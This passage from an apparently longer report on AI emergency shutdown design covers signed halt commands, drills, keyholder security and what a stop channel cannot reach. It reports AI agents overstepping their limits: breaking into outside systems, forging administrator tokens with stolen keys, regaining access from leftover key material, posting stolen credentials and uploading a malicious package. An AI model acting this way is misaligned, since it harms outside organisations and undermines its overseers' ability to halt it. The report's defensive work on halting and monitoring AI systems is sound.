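A keyholder with the right to halt may still choose not to, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. OpenAI's newer rule makes a pause the default after 30 minutes of doubt, which should make that less likely. The people OpenAI pages can also end the experiment themselves. The company plans to specify who decides on a pause and who approves a restart. The same rules would suit a deployed model, but its developer should also agree with officials beforehand on how to confirm that an outside order is genuine, so that staff don't have to choose between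 obeying a forgery and missing a deadline. oracore.dev's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*, a developer's blog post and therefore weak evidence, describes an order that gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take a model offline.

Agents also need a way to end their own tasks. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of a model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A control that ends only the agent's own task needs no keyholder, and an intruder gains little by misusing it.

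### Signatures that the stop servers check themselves

A zero-trust check on a halt command should work without the identity provider that staff use every day, so each stop server stores the five keyholders' public keys. These keys can verify a signature but can't create one. The command states the action, the region and a serial number that works only once. The stop server checks all three without contacting any other system, then counts the valid signatures.

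In this design, the stop server holds no signing key for an intruder to copy. At OpenAI, agents used a stolen signing key to forge administrator tokens for an internal service. On 19 July, a different model found key material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Keyholders' private keys would still work against the stop servers if stolen, so each key should never leave its keyholder's hardware device.

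Some ordinary zero-trust signals would hinder a legitimate emergency halt. A request to change a router is suspicious if it comes at an unusual hour or from an unusual country, but a keyholder may well be abroad at night when an emergency happens. The system should record those signals and alert the other keyholders, but not refuse the halt because of them.

For the test, engineers switch off the identity provider and send a correctly signed command, which should work. They then send yesterday's command again, a command signed with a retired key, and a command meant for Ireland but sent to Singapore. The stop servers should refuse all three.

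Keeping the stop channel independent means managing its keys by hand. Closing one account ends a departing employee's ordinary access everywhere, but if that person is a keyholder, someone also has to remove their key from three stop servers, and a forgotten key keeps working.

### Drills

In 2026 CISA tested two organisations by having its own staff attack them. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the attackers got into both. The water organisation quickly isolated the attackers, but the government one failed to act on its alerts. Two cases prove little, though they fit OpenAI's experience in June, when the alert worked but staff let the test continue.

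The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), which the non-profit uses to rate AI developers, lists a live emergency drill within the past 12 months and a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also calls for developers to be able to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Twelve hours is reasonable for replacing a faulty model but far too long for stopping these agents, which would make 288,000 payments in that time.

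A drill for the three-region deployment could run as follows:

1. Someone outside the on-call team raises a realistic alert without warning.
2. The staff on duty decide whether to halt, and an observer records how long they take.
3. Keyholders halt one region for real, using the out-of-band path.
4. A separate team searches the cloud company's usage and billing records for anything still running.
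5. Two people check the stop channel for tampering and approve the restart.

The fourth step guards against a false report of success. On 28 July OpenAI said it had deactivated the research prototype, and a day later staff found another version from the same family carrying little traffic. A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and a map of what depends on them. An inventory helps staff find remaining versions, but billing records can reveal machines that nobody entered in it.

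Drills need spare capacity. If each region normally runs at 60% of its capacity, halting one leaves the other two at:

(3 × 60%) ÷ 2 = 90%.

At 70% normal use, the load would reach 105% of capacity and customers would notice, so the developer has to keep normal use below two-thirds of capacity, at least during drills. It already promises to survive the loss of a region, so it should have most of the spare capacity this requires.

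Halting one region doesn't show that all three will stop together, because the recovery software behaves differently when no other region can take the traffic. The developer could rehearse a full halt on a small copy of the service and then, once a year, halt the real one for a few minutes at an announced time. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for AI shutdowns, and customers could test their plans during the announced halt.

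### What developers have published

OpenAI is building tools that can halt work across the company by type of workload, agent or test. These plans mainly concern research and testing, not a service that customers depend on. OpenAI has described them in some detail, including what the tools will halt, but it has not said which accounts and networks the tools will rely on or how it will keep agents away from them.

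Anthropic has concentrated on detection and isolation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed the company's own incidents and another that AISI had reported. According to its September assessment, Anthropic has made its monitoring more thorough, hardened its test environments and set security requirements for outside partners. Its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents and can block actions as they happen. These measures could reduce the number of emergencies, but they do not replace a halt that works when monitoring fails.

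Outside ratings suggest that practice varies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded "No public control plan found" for at least one developer. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the Chinese developer Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and urges another company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". A developer without a published plan may still have a good private one, and publishing full details would help an intruder. But a developer could safely publish how long its last drill took, how many copies of the model the drill missed, and whether the halt worked without the company's sign-in service.

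### The basis for each requirement

No source sets out this whole design for an AI stop channel. Some requirements come from published plans and criteria, while others are inferences from breaches of other systems.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Workloads can't change their own network boundaries | Source: OpenAI, for research systems; applying it to stop servers is an inference |
| No AI that the channel can halt administers it or changes its code unreviewed | Inference from the OpenAI incident and the clean source principle |
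| A halt also covers credentials, queued tasks and tools | Source: A-Team Insight |
| The halt works with the company's network and sign-in service down | Inference from the Facebook and Rogers outages |
| Keyholders use dedicated devices | Inference from the UK telecoms code, which covers network administrators |
| Those devices have no AI assistants | Inference from the clean source principle |
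| Halt keys need no activation, but other changes need approval and a delay | Inference from the Stryker attack and from the cost of delay |
| Named people may order a halt and approve a restart | Source: OpenAI and A-Team Insight |
| Stop servers verify signatures without the ordinary identity provider | Inference from the Storm-0558 and OpenAI incidents |
| At least one live drill a year | Source: Future of Life Institute |
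| An independent search for surviving copies after each halt | Inference from the version OpenAI found on 29 July |

Some of these inferences are stronger than others. The Rogers outage is good evidence that a shared network can block a repair, and it could block a halt in the same way. The evidence for banning AI assistants from keyholders' devices is weaker, since none of these incidents involved one. But the ban is easy to adopt, so a developer doesn't need much evidence to justify it.

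### What the channel cannot reach

Halting the three regions stops only the copies of the model that the developer runs. If an intruder has already copied the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they can run the model elsewhere. The developer can reduce this risk by locking its stored weights when it halts the servers. After its incident, OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

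A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a stop channel has no effect on those copies. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's finding that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A stop channel does affect the resellers, because their customers use the developer's servers, and the developer can close any reseller account it identifies.

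Other providers need their own stop channels. A customer's agent may run on the customer's server and switch automatically to another company's model when the first one stops responding. The agent then continues with the same credentials, which the developer's broker never held. Only the customer, or the services that accept those credentials, can revoke them. The developer should therefore keep a list of customers' emergency contacts outside its own network and use it during a serious halt to ask customers to revoke their agents' access. National borders are another obstacle. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call for China to build systems for AI emergency response, but a Chinese halt order would not by itself stop servers in Virginia.

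Some of an agent's effects also continue after it stops. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 systems installed it. At OpenAI, agents posted stolen credentials where other agents could find them and stored files in an outsider's account. Halting the models would not have removed the package or cancelled the credentials. Someone has to trace what the agents did and ask each affected organisation to repair the damage, so the stop channel should preserve the agents' logs when it shuts down their servers.
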